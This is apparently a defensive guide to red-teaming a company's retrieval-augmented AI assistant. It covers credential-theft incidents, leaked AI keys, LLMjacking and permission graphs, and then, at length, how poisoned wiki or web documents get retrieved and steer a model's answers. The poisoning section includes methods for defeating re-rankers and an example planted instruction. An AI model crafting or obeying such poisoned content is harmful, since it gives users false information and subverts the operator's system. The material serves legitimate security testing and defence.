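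### An employee's AI tool as the way in

In April 2026 the web-hosting company Vercel disclosed an intrusion that began with the compromise of Context.ai, an AI tool that a Vercel employee used. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google work account, then their Vercel account, then reached an internal environment and decrypted environment variables that Vercel classes as non-sensitive. Trend Micro traces the intrusion to password-stealing malware at Context.ai in about February.

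Vercel was not a Context.ai customer. According to a Context.ai statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026), at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. A list of the AI products Vercel had bought would have missed this connection. Red teams should check which outside applications engineers have connected to their work accounts, because each may hold a token that works without the engineer's password.

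### A path that began with no credentials

An outsider can also reach these tokens through an ordinary configuration error. In *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, Rehme, Piontek and Marx describe examining a large organisation's public AI assistant after reading about McKinsey. They work for Security Research Labs (SRLabs), a consultancy that sells such tests.

The researchers found the address of the assistant's server in code that every visitor's browser downloads. The developers had left a debugging feature switched on, so when the researchers sent one malformed request, the server returned an error page with its environment variables, including an administrator's username and password. The page also contained the system prompt.

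The password opened an administration panel where the researchers could read every conversation and uploaded file, change the assistant's settings and alter user accounts. The panel also displayed users' OAuth tokens in plain text, and these tokens, issued by Microsoft's identity service, still worked. One token gave access to every profile in the organisation's directory, which held millions of accounts. The researchers confirmed this with a single sample request and reported the flaws, which the organisation has fixed.

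They never attacked the model. SRLabs warns in *AI Security*, a page advertising its services, that this single case shows the path existed but not how common such paths are. Rehme and colleagues don't name the organisation, so outsiders can't check the details.

### How many keys leak

Developers also publish credentials by accident, usually by writing them into code. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.6 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved changes to code) in 2025, 34 per cent more than in 2024. It classes 1,275,105 of these as credentials for AI services, an increase of 81 per cent. They include 113,000 API keys for the Chinese model developer DeepSeek.

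GitGuardian sells secret scanning, so it benefits from alarming figures. It runs detectors over public commits, about 1.94 billion of them in 2025. Some detectors recognise the format of one provider's keys, while others look for random-looking strings in suspicious contexts. GitGuardian added 105 provider-specific detectors during the year, many of them for AI services, so part of the increase may come from better detection. The number of commits also grew by 43 per cent. *How Bad Can It Git*, an older academic study by Meli, McNiece and Reaves, analysed billions of GitHub files and also reports that accidental leaks are frequent, but it predates most of today's AI services.

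Many detected secrets don't work, but those that do can stay valid for years. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools and data, and confirmed that 2,117 (8.8 per cent) were valid. When it retested credentials that had been valid in 2022, over 64 per cent still worked in January 2026.

Secrets in private code matter more once an attacker has an engineer's account. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2 per cent of the internal repositories it monitored, against 5.6 per cent of public ones. The internal repositories presumably belong to GitGuardian's customers, who may not be typical. Of the incidents it recorded, 28 per cent occurred entirely outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence, where staff paste keys while fixing something urgent. The example assistant's ingestion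 job copies the company wiki every night, so if someone pastes a key into a wiki page, any colleague may be able to get it by asking the assistant a question.

GitGuardian counted 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 machines infected by Shai-Hulud 2, malware that spread through packages of reusable code in late 2025. At least 3,760 of those secrets still worked when GitGuardian checked. The average working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so deleting one copy achieves little. Fifty-nine per cent of the machines were build runners, which carry out a build system's jobs, rather than personal workstations.

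### Stolen model access

Criminals can use or resell a model API key even if it gives no access to documents. The security company Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" in May 2024 for the use of stolen cloud credentials to run models at the victim's expense (Clark, 2026, *LLMjacking evolved*). Sysdig's often-quoted estimate of $46,000 a day in costs was a modelled worst case, not an actual bill. Later that year, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reported a tenfold rise in model requests during July. By 2025, according to Clark, sellers on a black market were using proxy servers to pass buyers' requests to stolen accounts.

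More recent attackers often don't need to steal a key. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* reports that Pillar Security recorded about 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026 in a campaign that targeted unprotected models and resold access to them. Clark describes a further change on 12 June 2026, when someone found a server running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models that requires no login by default. They used the server's model to direct an automated hacking tool that looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits and chose the next step. The stage the tool ran most often extracted passwords and keys from captured files.

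All the targets that Sysdig saw were on private practice networks, and Clark says the tool's purpose is unclear. The case therefore shows what someone can build with free access to a model, but not that anyone has used the tool against a victim. Clark cites a count of roughly 175,000 Ollama servers exposed to the internet, so an assessment should look for model servers that need no key as well as try to steal keys.

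Testers can check how much damage a stolen key could do by making one request from outside the company's network and then reading the key's spending limit, so they don't have to run up a large bill. If the example company capped spending at twice its normal daily bill, a thief could cost it at most one extra day's bill per day. But once the thief reached the cap, the assistant would stop working for staff until the next day.

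### Is it realistic to hand over an account?

A manager might object that the company has made its accounts hard to steal, so an assumed-breach test skips the step most likely to stop a real attacker.

That is a good reason to report the likelihood of theft separately, as with the two scores for the stolen-account scenario. An assumed breach also doesn't test the login page or how well staff resist fraudulent emails, so the company has to cover those in separate tests.

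An attacker could realistically start with an engineer's credentials. The Drift attacker used GitHub access tokens, the Vercel attacker got in through an employee's account, and the SRLabs researchers had an administrator's password after one request to the server. These cases can't show how often credentials are stolen, but they show that companies can lose them in ways that a strong login page doesn't prevent.

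The other reason is time. The Drift attacker was in Salesloft's GitHub account by March and was using customers' tokens in August. A red team with three weeks could spend all of them failing to steal a login, and the company would have learned nothing about the service accounts behind it. Security Boulevard (2025) quotes a practitioner named Atkinson, who says that even in mature organisations, red teams keep finding overlooked paths from modest access to the highest privileges. He gives no count, and he was arguing for continuous mapping of such paths, a service that vendors sell.

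The account of an ordinary engineer who maintains the assistant is a better starting point for the red team than the chief cloud administrator's. With the administrator's account, the team would succeed at almost everything and the company would learn little. A second test could start from a build runner, since many of the machines compromised by Shai-Hulud were build runners.

### Setting up the test

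A plan for the example assistant could look like this:

| Part of the plan | Terms |
|---|---|
| Starting identity | A new account with the same permissions as an engineer who maintains the assistant, already logged in on a company laptop |
| Permitted steps | List what the account can reach, read code and build settings, search them for credentials, and use those credentials on an agreed list of systems |
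| Goals | Read the salary canary and a canary question in the logs, add a marked passage to the corpus, show that the system prompt could be changed, and call the supplier's model from outside the network |
| Evidence | For each step, the time, the identity used, the permission that allowed it, and the smallest output that proves it |
| Stopping point | The team reaches every goal or runs out of time; it stops at once if it finds a credential that belongs to another company |

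The red team needs a new account because a borrowed one would mix the team's actions with the real engineer's in the logs. To prove that it could change the system prompt, the team can record the permission and make the change on a test copy. The marked passage should be harmless text on a subject that nobody is likely to ask about. Opening the canary is enough to prove access to the salary folder, just as one sample request was enough for Rehme and colleagues.

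If the team can't get from the engineer's account to the ingestion credential in the first week, the company can hand over that credential so the team can try the remaining steps. The team must disclose this in the final report. Otherwise readers will think it found a complete path, when a control had stopped it.

### Counting what one account can reach

The CyberWire's *From Access to Attack Paths* explains that the danger of a compromised identity depends on which other identities an attacker can reach and control from it. A permission graph shows people, service accounts and resources as points, with an arrow wherever one gives access to another. The red team starts at the engineer's account and follows every arrow to find what an attacker could reach.

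Suppose there are ten things an attacker might want to do with the example assistant. A careful design would divide seven of them among four service accounts and give the other three to none:

| Service account | What it needs to do |
|---|---|
| Answering | Search every passage; read the system prompt; call the supplier's model |
| Ingestion | Read every original document; change the corpus |
| Ticketing | Read and update tickets |
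| Logging | Add log entries |
| None | Change the system prompt; read the logs; delete the logs |

To keep the count simple, we assume the engineer's own login allows none of the ten actions directly, but the engineer can look up service-account credentials in the cloud console. In the simplest design, developers in a hurry create one service account for everything and give it full rights. An attacker with the engineer's login can then look up that account's credentials and use them to do all ten.

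Splitting the work among four service accounts helps less than it seems to. If the engineer can look up all four credentials, the attacker can still do seven of the ten things, because the company has removed only the three that no service account needed. If the engineer can look up only the answering account's credential, the attacker can do three of the ten.

Even then, the attacker can read the salary documents. The answering account can search every passage, and the search code removes restricted ones only afterwards, so an attacker who queries the database directly avoids that code. To prevent this, the database itself would have to check each user's identity, using a token that the answering account can't forge. The attacker could then search only what the engineer may read. But the application would have to handle tokens for every user, and if it stored them carelessly, an intruder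 could collect them, as the SRLabs researchers could have done.

If the engineer can release a new version of the ingestion job without approval, an attacker with the engineer's credentials can also change the job's code to copy documents or alter the corpus. The attacker can then use all the access the ingestion credential grants without seeing the credential itself.

| Design | Actions possible, out of 10 | Can the attacker read the salary canary? |
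|---|---|---|
| One service account for everything | 10 | Yes |
| Four accounts, all open to the engineer | 7 | Yes |
| Four accounts, only answering open to the engineer | 3 | Yes, by searching the database directly |
| The same, and the database checks who is asking | 3 | No, unless the engineer may read it |
| The same, but the engineer can release ingestion code alone | 5 | Yes, through the ingestion job |

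The third and fourth designs have the same count, although only one of them exposes salaries, so a company should use the count to find unnecessary permissions and the canary to test whether the most sensitive data are safe. Real graphs are also more complicated. For example, engineers often need to read logs to fix faults, which would add one to every row except the first.

### Controls the test should try

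Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use what they steal. The red team can copy a token, wait until it should have expired and try it again. It should do the same with any refresh token, since the Drift attacker stole those too and a refresh token can outlast many access tokens. It should also ask the company to revoke the token and measure how long that takes to work. After the theft, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets for its outside integrations every week. That shortens the life of a forgotten token, but expiry alone would not reliably have prevented the export, because the attacker had been in Cloudflare's Salesforce account for less than five days and the export took minutes.

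Least privilege, the practice of giving each account only the permissions it needs, limits what a thief can do with stolen credentials. For example, after the Drift theft, Drift customer Elastic found that its Salesforce data were unaffected and that the attacker could have reached only one email account, through Drift's email connection. For each service account, testers can list what the product needs, then try something not on the list. In an illustrative example from SRLabs, an assistant has six permissions and uses two. The unused ones include reading every ticket and calling the user-administration API.

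Permissions can also depend on where a request comes from. Drift's genuine traffic came from a known set of IP addresses, and Salesloft told customers to treat successful connections from any other address as suspect. Cloudflare now recommends restricting such connections by address. The red team can test whether such a restriction works by trying a service account's token from a machine outside the company. The team should record separately whether the attempt raises an alert.

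Hardware-backed login, such as the security keys the example company's engineers use, makes a stolen password much less useful. Testers should check that no older login method still accepts a password alone. They should then copy a browser session from the test laptop to another machine. Van Tuyl points out that browsers store cookies and tokens issued after the user has passed the login checks, so a thief who copies them may not need the key. In an anecdote from Bitdefender, which sells security products, a client's malware defences worked, but testers hijacked users' sessions through OAuth and reached one of the client's online services. If copied sessions work for weeks on another machine, the stolen-account scenario's feasibility score of 1 is too low.

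Separate approval for corpus changes means that a second person must agree before anyone can add or alter what the assistant retrieves. Companies tend to put this check in the wiki or document system, where people normally make edits. An attacker with the ingestion credential can skip it by writing to the vector database. The red team should therefore try to add its marked passage through the wiki, through a change to the ingestion code, and directly to the database. The approver should also use a separate account with its own login. If the engineer can approve their own change or give themselves the approver's role, an attacker with the engineer's account can too.

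## How does a poisoned document change what a retrieval system answers?

A poisoned document is one that an attacker writes or alters so that a RAG system will repeat its contents to other users. The attacker doesn't have to change the model or the user's question. But the document must get into the corpus, rank among the few passages the search gives the model, and lead the model to the attacker's answer. An intruder with an engineer's credentials could add the document directly to the vector database. In the example assistant, any employee could add it by editing the wiki.

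### How the search ranks passages

The search compares the embedding of the question, q, with the embedding of each passage, t. A common measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · t) / (|q| × |t|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is the first number in q times the first in t, plus the second times the second, and so on. The bottom is the product of the two embeddings' lengths, where a length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If q is (3, 4) and t is (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96 out of a maximum of 1. With the same q, a passage at (4, −3) scores 0.

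Some systems use the dot product alone, which favours long embeddings. A passage at (8, 6) has the same cosine similarity to the question as one at (4, 3), but twice the dot product. This gives an attacker another way to raise a passage's score. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found the dot product more vulnerable than cosine similarity, especially when the attacker knew the embedding model's parameters.

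The search then keeps the k passages with the highest scores. In the example assistant k is 5, so the search keeps a single poisoned passage if it scores higher than the fifth-best genuine one. The hundreds of thousands of lower-ranked passages don't affect this, so a larger corpus protects the assistant only if it contains more close matches for the same question.

### Two conditions for a successful attack

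Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, treat the attack as an optimisation problem. For each target question Q, the attacker wants the model to give a chosen answer R:

model(Q, top k passages for Q from D + P) = R

Here D is the genuine corpus and P is the set of poisoned passages. The attacker chooses P to make the equation true for as many target questions as possible. Two conditions must hold. The search must retrieve the poisoned passage, because a passage outside the top k cannot affect the answer, and the model must answer R after reading it. Zou and colleagues simplify the second condition by checking that the model answers R when the poisoned passage is the only one it receives. They reason that it will then be more likely to answer R when other passages are present, although genuine passages may still outweigh the false one.

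The two conditions can conflict. A copy of the question would be an excellent match but would contain no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore join two pieces of text: one that attracts the search, and a short false account that supports R. For an attacker who knows nothing about the embedding model, the first piece is simply the question itself. Their results on Natural Questions, a set of search queries with answers in Wikipedia, show what each piece contributes:

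| Contents of the poisoned passage | Share of poisoned passages retrieved | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 100% | 3% |
| The false account only | 48% | 69% |
| Both | 96% | 97% |

The first piece isn't always necessary. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several documents, the false account alone succeeded every time, probably because it already resembled the question closely.

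For the main experiment, Zou and colleagues took 100 questions from each of three datasets and planted five poisoned passages per question. The simulated attacker knew the exact question but could not read the corpus or query the model. These are the results for an attacker who also had no access to the embedding model, across eight language models including GPT-4:

| Dataset | Genuine texts in the corpus | Attack success rate |
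|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 88–97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 93–99% |
| MS-MARCO (web pages) | 8,841,823 | 89–96% |

The attack was easier than the size of these corpora suggests, because the system gave the model five passages and the attacker had planted five, so the model often saw only planted passages. The attack succeeded less often when the system retrieved more than five.

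### False facts, planted instructions and poisoned training data

The attacker in those tests planted false facts. A poisoned document can instead contain an instruction, which makes it an indirect prompt injection. For example, a document could falsely state "The helpdesk's new number is 5550", or it could instruct the model to give that number whenever someone asks for help. A filter that looks for commands may catch the instruction, but the false fact looks like any other sentence in a company wiki.

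It is unclear whether planted instructions or false facts work better. Zou and colleagues succeeded on 97 per cent of the Natural Questions targets with false facts and 62 per cent with instructions. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, PoisonedRAG's false facts succeeded 62 per cent of the time and instructions 94 per cent. The original experiments used Google's PaLM 2, which is no longer available, while Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, and they attribute PoisonedRAG's lower score mainly to this difference. A red team should therefore try both methods on the company's own system.

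Training-data poisoning is a different attack, in which the attacker gets harmful examples into the data a model learns from. This changes the model's weights, and the developer may have to retrain the model to remove the effect. *TRIS* (2026) points out that corpus poisoning requires only access to the corpus. It takes effect when the system indexes the poisoned document and should stop when the company removes every copy. A company that uses another firm's model through an API can't inspect that model's training data, but it can test and clean its own corpus.

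An attacker could also tamper with the embedding model. *DisarmRAG* (2025) describes an attacker who alters one so that it retrieves a malicious instruction for a chosen question, then publishes it in a public model repository. The paper justifies this approach by claiming that poisoning the corpus alone is not enough to mislead a RAG system. The results above contradict that as a general claim, but a company that downloads its embedding model should still check who published it.

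### From five documents to one

Planting five documents for every question is conspicuous, so later researchers tried planting only one. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduces CorruptRAG, in which a single passage describes the correct answer as outdated and presents the attacker's answer as current. On Natural Questions, it misled four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, in 85 to 97 per cent of cases. PoisonedRAG, also limited to one passage and without access to the embedding model, did so in 52 to 69 per cent. The search retrieved nearly all the passages from both attacks, so the difference came from how the models responded to them.

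*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a story around the claim that an answer has changed. The poisoned passage presents the old answer as once accepted, describes made-up events that overturned it, and lists authorities that supposedly endorse the new one. A single passage per question misled four small models in 61 to 91 per cent of cases. In the paper's tests on Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG put a poisoned passage at the top of the search ranking for 90 per cent of questions but succeeded on only 30 to 46 per cent. ToxicRAG reached the top for 47 per cent and succeeded on 86 to 91 per cent. A tester who recorded only the ranking would have wrongly judged PoisonedRAG the more dangerous attack.

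The highest figures probably overstate the threat. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages alongside 100 poisoned ones, so nearly half the corpus was poisoned. On MS-MARCO, with 9,139 genuine passages, the success rate was 61 to 63 per cent. Each figure also comes from a single run. With the same model, embedding model and k, ToxicRAG scored 88 per cent on Natural Questions in the main experiment and 71 per cent in a later comparison.

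A single poisoned document can also leave the rest of the system looking normal. In *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026), the attacker asks the public chatbot six questions to learn which claims and sources it relies on, then adds one document. When the researchers tried 100 unrelated questions, the system never retrieved that document. Routine quality checks would probably miss such a document unless they included the target question.

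Even a genuine document can have the same effect if it is out of date. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports tests on GPT-5.5, a much newer model than those in most poisoning research. Without retrieval, the model answered 92 to 100 per cent of the questions correctly. Outdated documents misled it on 74 of 83 medical questions (89 per cent), but on only 12 of 46 legal questions, 2 of 15 on policy and 2 of 18 on code. The last three samples are too small to rank against one another, but the medical result is reason not to assume that a better model will ignore bad documents. It also suggests that an employee could attack a system without inventing anything, by putting an old version of a policy back in the shared folder.

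### A worked example

Suppose an employee who has forgotten their password asks the example assistant for the helpdesk's number. Passages A, B and C give the correct number, while D and E discuss passwords without giving one. An attacker has three poisoned wiki pages, P1 to P3, that give a false number. The scores below are invented.

| Passage | Source | Similarity | Similarity after source weighting |
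|---|---|---|---|
| A: helpdesk contact page | IT folder | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| B: password guide | IT folder | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C: checklist for new staff | Wiki | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| D: security-key guide | IT folder | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| E: notes on locked accounts | Wiki | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| P1: poisoned | Wiki | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| P2: poisoned | Wiki | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| P3: poisoned | Wiki | 0.85 | 0.68 |

Source weighting multiplies each score by a measure of trust in the source, here 1 for the IT folder, which only the IT department can edit, and 0.8 for the wiki. Re-ranking replaces the similarity scores with the re-ranker's judgement of how well each passage answers the question. The model would receive different evidence in each case:

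| Case | Passages the model receives | True number | False number |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoned pages | A, B, C, D, E | 3 | 0 |
| P1 only | P1, A, B, C, D | 3 | 1 |
| All three | P1, P2, P3, A, B | 2 | 3 |
| All three, and the re-ranker marks down pages that merely repeat the question | A, B, C, D, P1 | 3 | 1 |
| All three, written as direct answers that the re-ranker scores highly | P1, P2, P3, A, B | 2 | 3 |
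| All three, with source weighting | A, B, D, P1, P2 | 2 | 2 |

A model that followed the majority would still give the true number with one poisoned page, but it would give the false number with three. A model doesn't simply count passages, though, and if P1 included a claim that the number had changed last week, the model might rely on P1 over the other three.

Source weighting replaces one poisoned page with D, which gives no number. It also lowers the score of C, a genuine wiki page with the true number, which would have ranked third with its original score of 0.76. For a subject this sensitive, the company could instead let only the IT folder supply helpdesk numbers, so the model would receive two passages with the true number and none with the false one. But this rule would fail if an attacker gained permission to edit the IT folder.

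### Re-ranking and multi-step searches

Nie, Li and colleagues tested how much re-ranking and chunking interfere with poisoning in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026). Against GPT-4o on Natural Questions, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 88 per cent of the time when the system retrieved whole documents, but only 13 per cent when it split documents into chunks and re-ranked them. Splitting can separate the text that gets a poisoned document retrieved from the text that contains the false answer, and the re-ranker ranks passages higher when they make sense by themselves.

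Nie and colleagues then designed an attack for this kind of system. They wrote each passage so that any chunk of it would contain both the subject and a complete false answer, and used open-source re-rankers to refine the wording. The success rate rose to 92 per cent, compared with 56 per cent when they wrote the passages without the re-rankers. Re-ranking therefore stops careless attackers much better than careful ones. They tested only two re-rankers, both open-source, so a company that uses a commercial one needs to include it in its own test.

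Poisoning has less predictable effects on agents that search several times. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, a simple agent that could repeat its searches gave the attacker's answer in 52 to 72 per cent of cases, less often than the basic system did. In their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues also found poisoning less effective in multi-turn conversations, where the system rewrites each question before searching. A design that skips retrieval when the model doesn't need it was even more resistant. But repeated searches also give an attacker more opportunities. *KidnapRAG* (2026) describes an attacker who publishes several documents to steer an agent from one search to the next.

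*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied agents that search the web and write long reports. For many common subjects, the agents kept returning to the same Reddit and Wikipedia pages. Adding as few as 13 words to one such page could get the planted text retrieved in 57 to 76 per cent of runs and cited in 38 to 51 per cent of reports. The attacker needed to know the subject but not the user's wording or the agent's search terms.

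According to *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), an attacker who publishes a new web page will struggle to get an agent to find it when the agent invents its own search terms. Editing a page that the agent already uses avoids this problem. The survey adds that, for OpenAI's and Google's research agents, researchers only analysed which pages the agents retrieved and cited, and did not carry out complete attacks.

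### Does the attacker need to know the question and have write access?

The main objection to this research is that it assumes, perhaps wrongly, that attackers know what users will ask and can add documents to the corpus.

A poisoned document can work even if the attacker doesn't know the exact question. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase each target question without changing the poisoned passages, and the attack still succeeded in 79 to 93 per cent of cases. In *MIRAGE* (2025), the attacker starts without knowing the users' questions or their subjects. The attacker picks a fact to distort, generates questions that people might ask about it, and writes a single document to match them. The researchers then test the document on real questions that they didn't use to prepare it. Questions are even easier to guess inside a company, because any employee knows that colleagues ask about forgotten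 passwords, expense claims and remaining leave.

Write access is a stronger objection, because without it there is no attack. Lu and colleagues explicitly leave open whether any particular system would grant it. The answer differs for each source that feeds the corpus:

| Write path | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Shared drive | Permission to edit a folder that the ingestion job reads, or a colleague willing to save a file there |
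| Wiki | An employee's account, plus an approver's consent if the company requires it |
| Support tickets | If the corpus includes tickets, often only the ability to email the helpdesk or fill in a public form |
| Crawled web pages | Control of a page on the crawler's list, or permission to edit or comment on one |
| Stored conversations or memories | Ordinary use of the assistant, if it saves them where other users' searches can find them |
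| Cloud storage or vector database | A stolen credential or an overly generous cloud role |

Outsiders may not need an account to plant a poisoned document. In *Confundo* (2026), the attacker has no access to the target system and can't query it, but prepares documents for it to collect later. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia documents.

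The example assistant doesn't index tickets, but its ticketing tool reads them. If an outsider can open a ticket, their text can reach the model without passing through the corpus. A source-approval rule for the wiki would not affect this path, so the team should test the path separately.

Kennedy Torkura, co-founder of the cloud-security company Mitigant, demonstrates the cloud-storage path in the talk *Leveraging Adversary Emulation for GenAI Red Teaming*, using a script that lists the knowledge bases in an Amazon cloud account, finds the storage behind one of them and uploads an unrelated file. This tests whether a stolen cloud credential can write to the corpus, but not whether the search would retrieve the file or the model would rely on it.

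The objection is therefore right about some systems. If two librarians approve every document in a closed corpus, an attacker would need to use one of their accounts or deceive them to poison it. The objection is weak for the example assistant, because 2,000 people can edit the wiki and the ingestion job copies their changes every night.

### Defences and what they cost

**Provenance and approval.** A provenance record states who wrote a document, where it came from and who approved it. The search can then exclude sources the company doesn't trust or rank them lower. Unlike a filter, this doesn't depend on how convincing the text is. *RAGSentinel* (2026) argues that attackers make poisoned documents relevant, fluent and plausible, so a defence that examines only the text relies on something the attacker controls.

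The main drawback of approval is the staff time it takes. If employees changed 200 wiki pages a day and each check took two minutes, the example company would spend almost seven hours a day on approvals. It could require approval only for subjects where a false answer would do real damage, such as bank details, access requests and helpdesk contacts. The retrieval system shouldn't automatically rank newer documents higher, because a poisoned document is often the newest. Ranking by date doesn't reliably solve the problem of outdated documents either. *Stale-Document Poisoning* reports that ranking by date reduced GPT-4o's wrong answers from 62 to 53 per cent in one medical test but made no real difference in another.

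Adding genuine documents can make poisoning less effective. When Zhang and colleagues added many more texts with correct answers to the Natural Questions corpus, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62 to 3 per cent, and the rate for one version of CorruptRAG fell from 88 to 20 per cent. A company can't do this for every subject, but it could give the correct helpdesk number on several protected pages. It would then have to update all of them whenever the number changed.

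**Isolating passages.** *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduces RobustRAG, which divides the retrieved passages into groups, asks the model for an answer from each group, and combines the answers. A poisoned passage can then affect only its own group's answer. If the example assistant put each of its five passages in a separate group, it would make at least 50,000 model calls a day instead of 10,000. Isolation may also worsen answers to questions that require facts from several passages.

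*PRA-RAG* (2026) gives a limit for a related method that compares answers from every possible subset of the retrieved passages. The method is safe only if more than half of the subsets contain no poison. Five passages form ten pairs, of which six are clean if one passage is poisoned but only three if two are. If the system compares answers from single passages instead, it can tolerate at most two poisoned passages out of five. The paper assumes that planting many passages would be impractical for an attacker, which is doubtful for a wiki where anyone can create three pages in ten minutes. The company could allow only one passage per author into the top five, though an attacker with several accounts could get around that.

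**Filtering.** *TrustRAG* (2025) sorts the retrieved passages into two clusters by their embeddings and looks for a suspiciously tight one, since poisoned passages for the same question tend to resemble one another. This stage doesn't remove a poisoned passage that falls in a cluster with genuine ones. A later stage compares the claims in the remaining passages and tries to resolve conflicts. A simpler filter measures perplexity, or how poorly a language model predicts the text, and rejects passages that look unnatural.

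In their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues measured these defences on Natural Questions:

| Attack | Measure | No defence | Perplexity filter | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Attack success | 62% | 60% | 31% | 5% |
| PoisonedRAG | Correct answers | 27% | 27% | 43% | 68% |
| Planted instruction | Attack success | 94% | 94% | 28% | 3% |
| Planted instruction | Correct answers | 2% | 3% | 39% | 72% |
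| CorruptRAG (rewritten by a model) | Attack success | 88% | 89% | 26% | 4% |
| CorruptRAG (rewritten by a model) | Correct answers | 4% | 4% | 46% | 70% |

The perplexity filter barely helped, because a language model had written much of the poison in ordinary prose. RobustRAG and TrustRAG helped, but they also reduce accuracy when there is no effective attack. One attack in the benchmark, Phantom, never succeeded against the undefended system, which answered 99 per cent of those questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 84 per cent with RobustRAG and 82 per cent with TrustRAG. The defences themselves probably caused much of that loss.

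TrustRAG's low attack success rates also depend on the attacker. It reduced success on GPT-4o only from 92 to 69 per cent against passages that Nie and colleagues wrote with chunking and re-ranking in mind. A company buying a filter should therefore ask whether anyone has tested it against attacks designed for the whole system.

RAGForensics, the method in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), traces a reported wrong answer to the passages responsible. It repeats the search, identifies and removes those passages, then searches again until it finds no poisoned text in the top k results. More than one round may be needed because removing one poisoned passage can move another into the top k. Tracing can't help the first user who gets the wrong answer, and it works only if the assistant keeps a record linking each answer to its passages. The example assistant's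 logs already contain that information.

### A safe test

The red team should do most of its work on a copy of the corpus that staff can't query. The copy should use the same chunking, embedding model, re-ranker, filters and language model as the live system. The team can then, without misleading anyone, plant a false helpdesk number and see which number the assistant gives. Lu and colleagues similarly kept their poisoned documents out of public search engines and live products.

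The live system needs a smaller test to show whether the write path works. The team can invent a meeting room, the Alder Room, and publish three ordinary pages that give its projector code as 4417. It then uses a test account to add one wiki page that gives the code as 9052. Both codes are harmless markers. The three ordinary pages are necessary because, without competing pages, the model would almost certainly repeat the code from the added page. The team should label all the pages as test material in a field that the company can see but the search doesn't index.

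The team first asks the test questions on the unaltered copy and records the answers. It then plants one poisoned page, and later three, and repeats the questions in different wordings. For each attempt, it records the passages from the first search, those that remain after re-ranking and filtering, and the final answer. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) adds that testers should measure how much genuine evidence remains, because even a poisoned page that the model ignores can do harm by pushing out correct pages.

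Suppose the team tries 20 wordings five times each. The poisoned page reaches the model in 60 of the 100 attempts, and the model gives the false answer in 45 of those:

- **Retrieval rate:** 60/100 = 60 per cent.
- **Answer rate once retrieved:** 45/60 = 75 per cent.
- **Attack success rate:** 0.60 × 0.75 = 45 per cent.

If source weighting then cuts the retrieval rate to 20 per cent and the answer rate stays the same, the success rate falls to 15 per cent. A change to the system prompt could produce the same success rate by cutting the answer rate to 25 per cent instead. Developers could not tell from the success rate alone which part had improved. The search will usually return the same passages for the same wording, so the retrieval rate is based on 20 different wordings rather than 100 independent tests.

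When measuring retrieval, the team should count only the poisoned page written for the question under test. Lu and colleagues counted any poisoned passage, including those aimed at other questions, which they acknowledge makes their retrieval figures less informative. The team should also ask roughly 100 unrelated questions to check that the planted page doesn't come up for them. It should measure separately whether anyone receives an alert about the new page.

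### Proving that the poison is gone

Deleting the wiki page may not remove its content from the assistant. The ingestion job copies new and changed documents, and if it checks only for those, it may miss the deletion. The page's passages and embeddings would then stay in the vector database, and the assistant would continue to use them. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that planted content can persist across questions and sessions.

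The company should therefore delete the live test page in the normal way, wait for the next ingestion run, and let the red team check each place where a copy could remain:

| Place | Evidence of removal |
|---|---|
| Wiki and document folders | The page and any duplicates are gone, and nobody can restore an old version without approval |
| Passage store and vector database | A search by document ID returns no passages or embeddings |
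| Search and answer caches | The original questions no longer return the marker, even from an account that asked them before |
| Saved conversations and memories | No stored summary contains the marker |
| Replicas and backups | Replicas no longer contain it, and the restoration procedure removes it before the assistant goes back online |

The team should search by document ID because a top-k search can miss a leftover passage. If k is five, for example, the search would miss a passage that ranks sixth for every test question, even if it ranks first for a question nobody tried. The team should also search for the marker's text, since a second copy of the page could have a different ID. The logs can keep the marker as evidence, as long as the assistant doesn't retrieve from them.

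Torkura recommends testing rollback as well. If the cloud storage keeps old versions of files, the company can restore the corpus to its state before the attack, which may be much quicker than rebuilding it. But restoring the files doesn't restore the vector database, and a full rollback would discard every legitimate edit made since then. The company should rehearse the rollback on the copy and time how long the assistant keeps giving the false answer after someone reports it.

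## How can questions pull confidential documents out of a retrieval system?

An attacker may be able to read confidential documents through the chat window alone, without the write access needed to poison the corpus, because a RAG system is designed to find text and pass it on. Whether an answer counts as a leak depends on who asked and what the document's owner intended.

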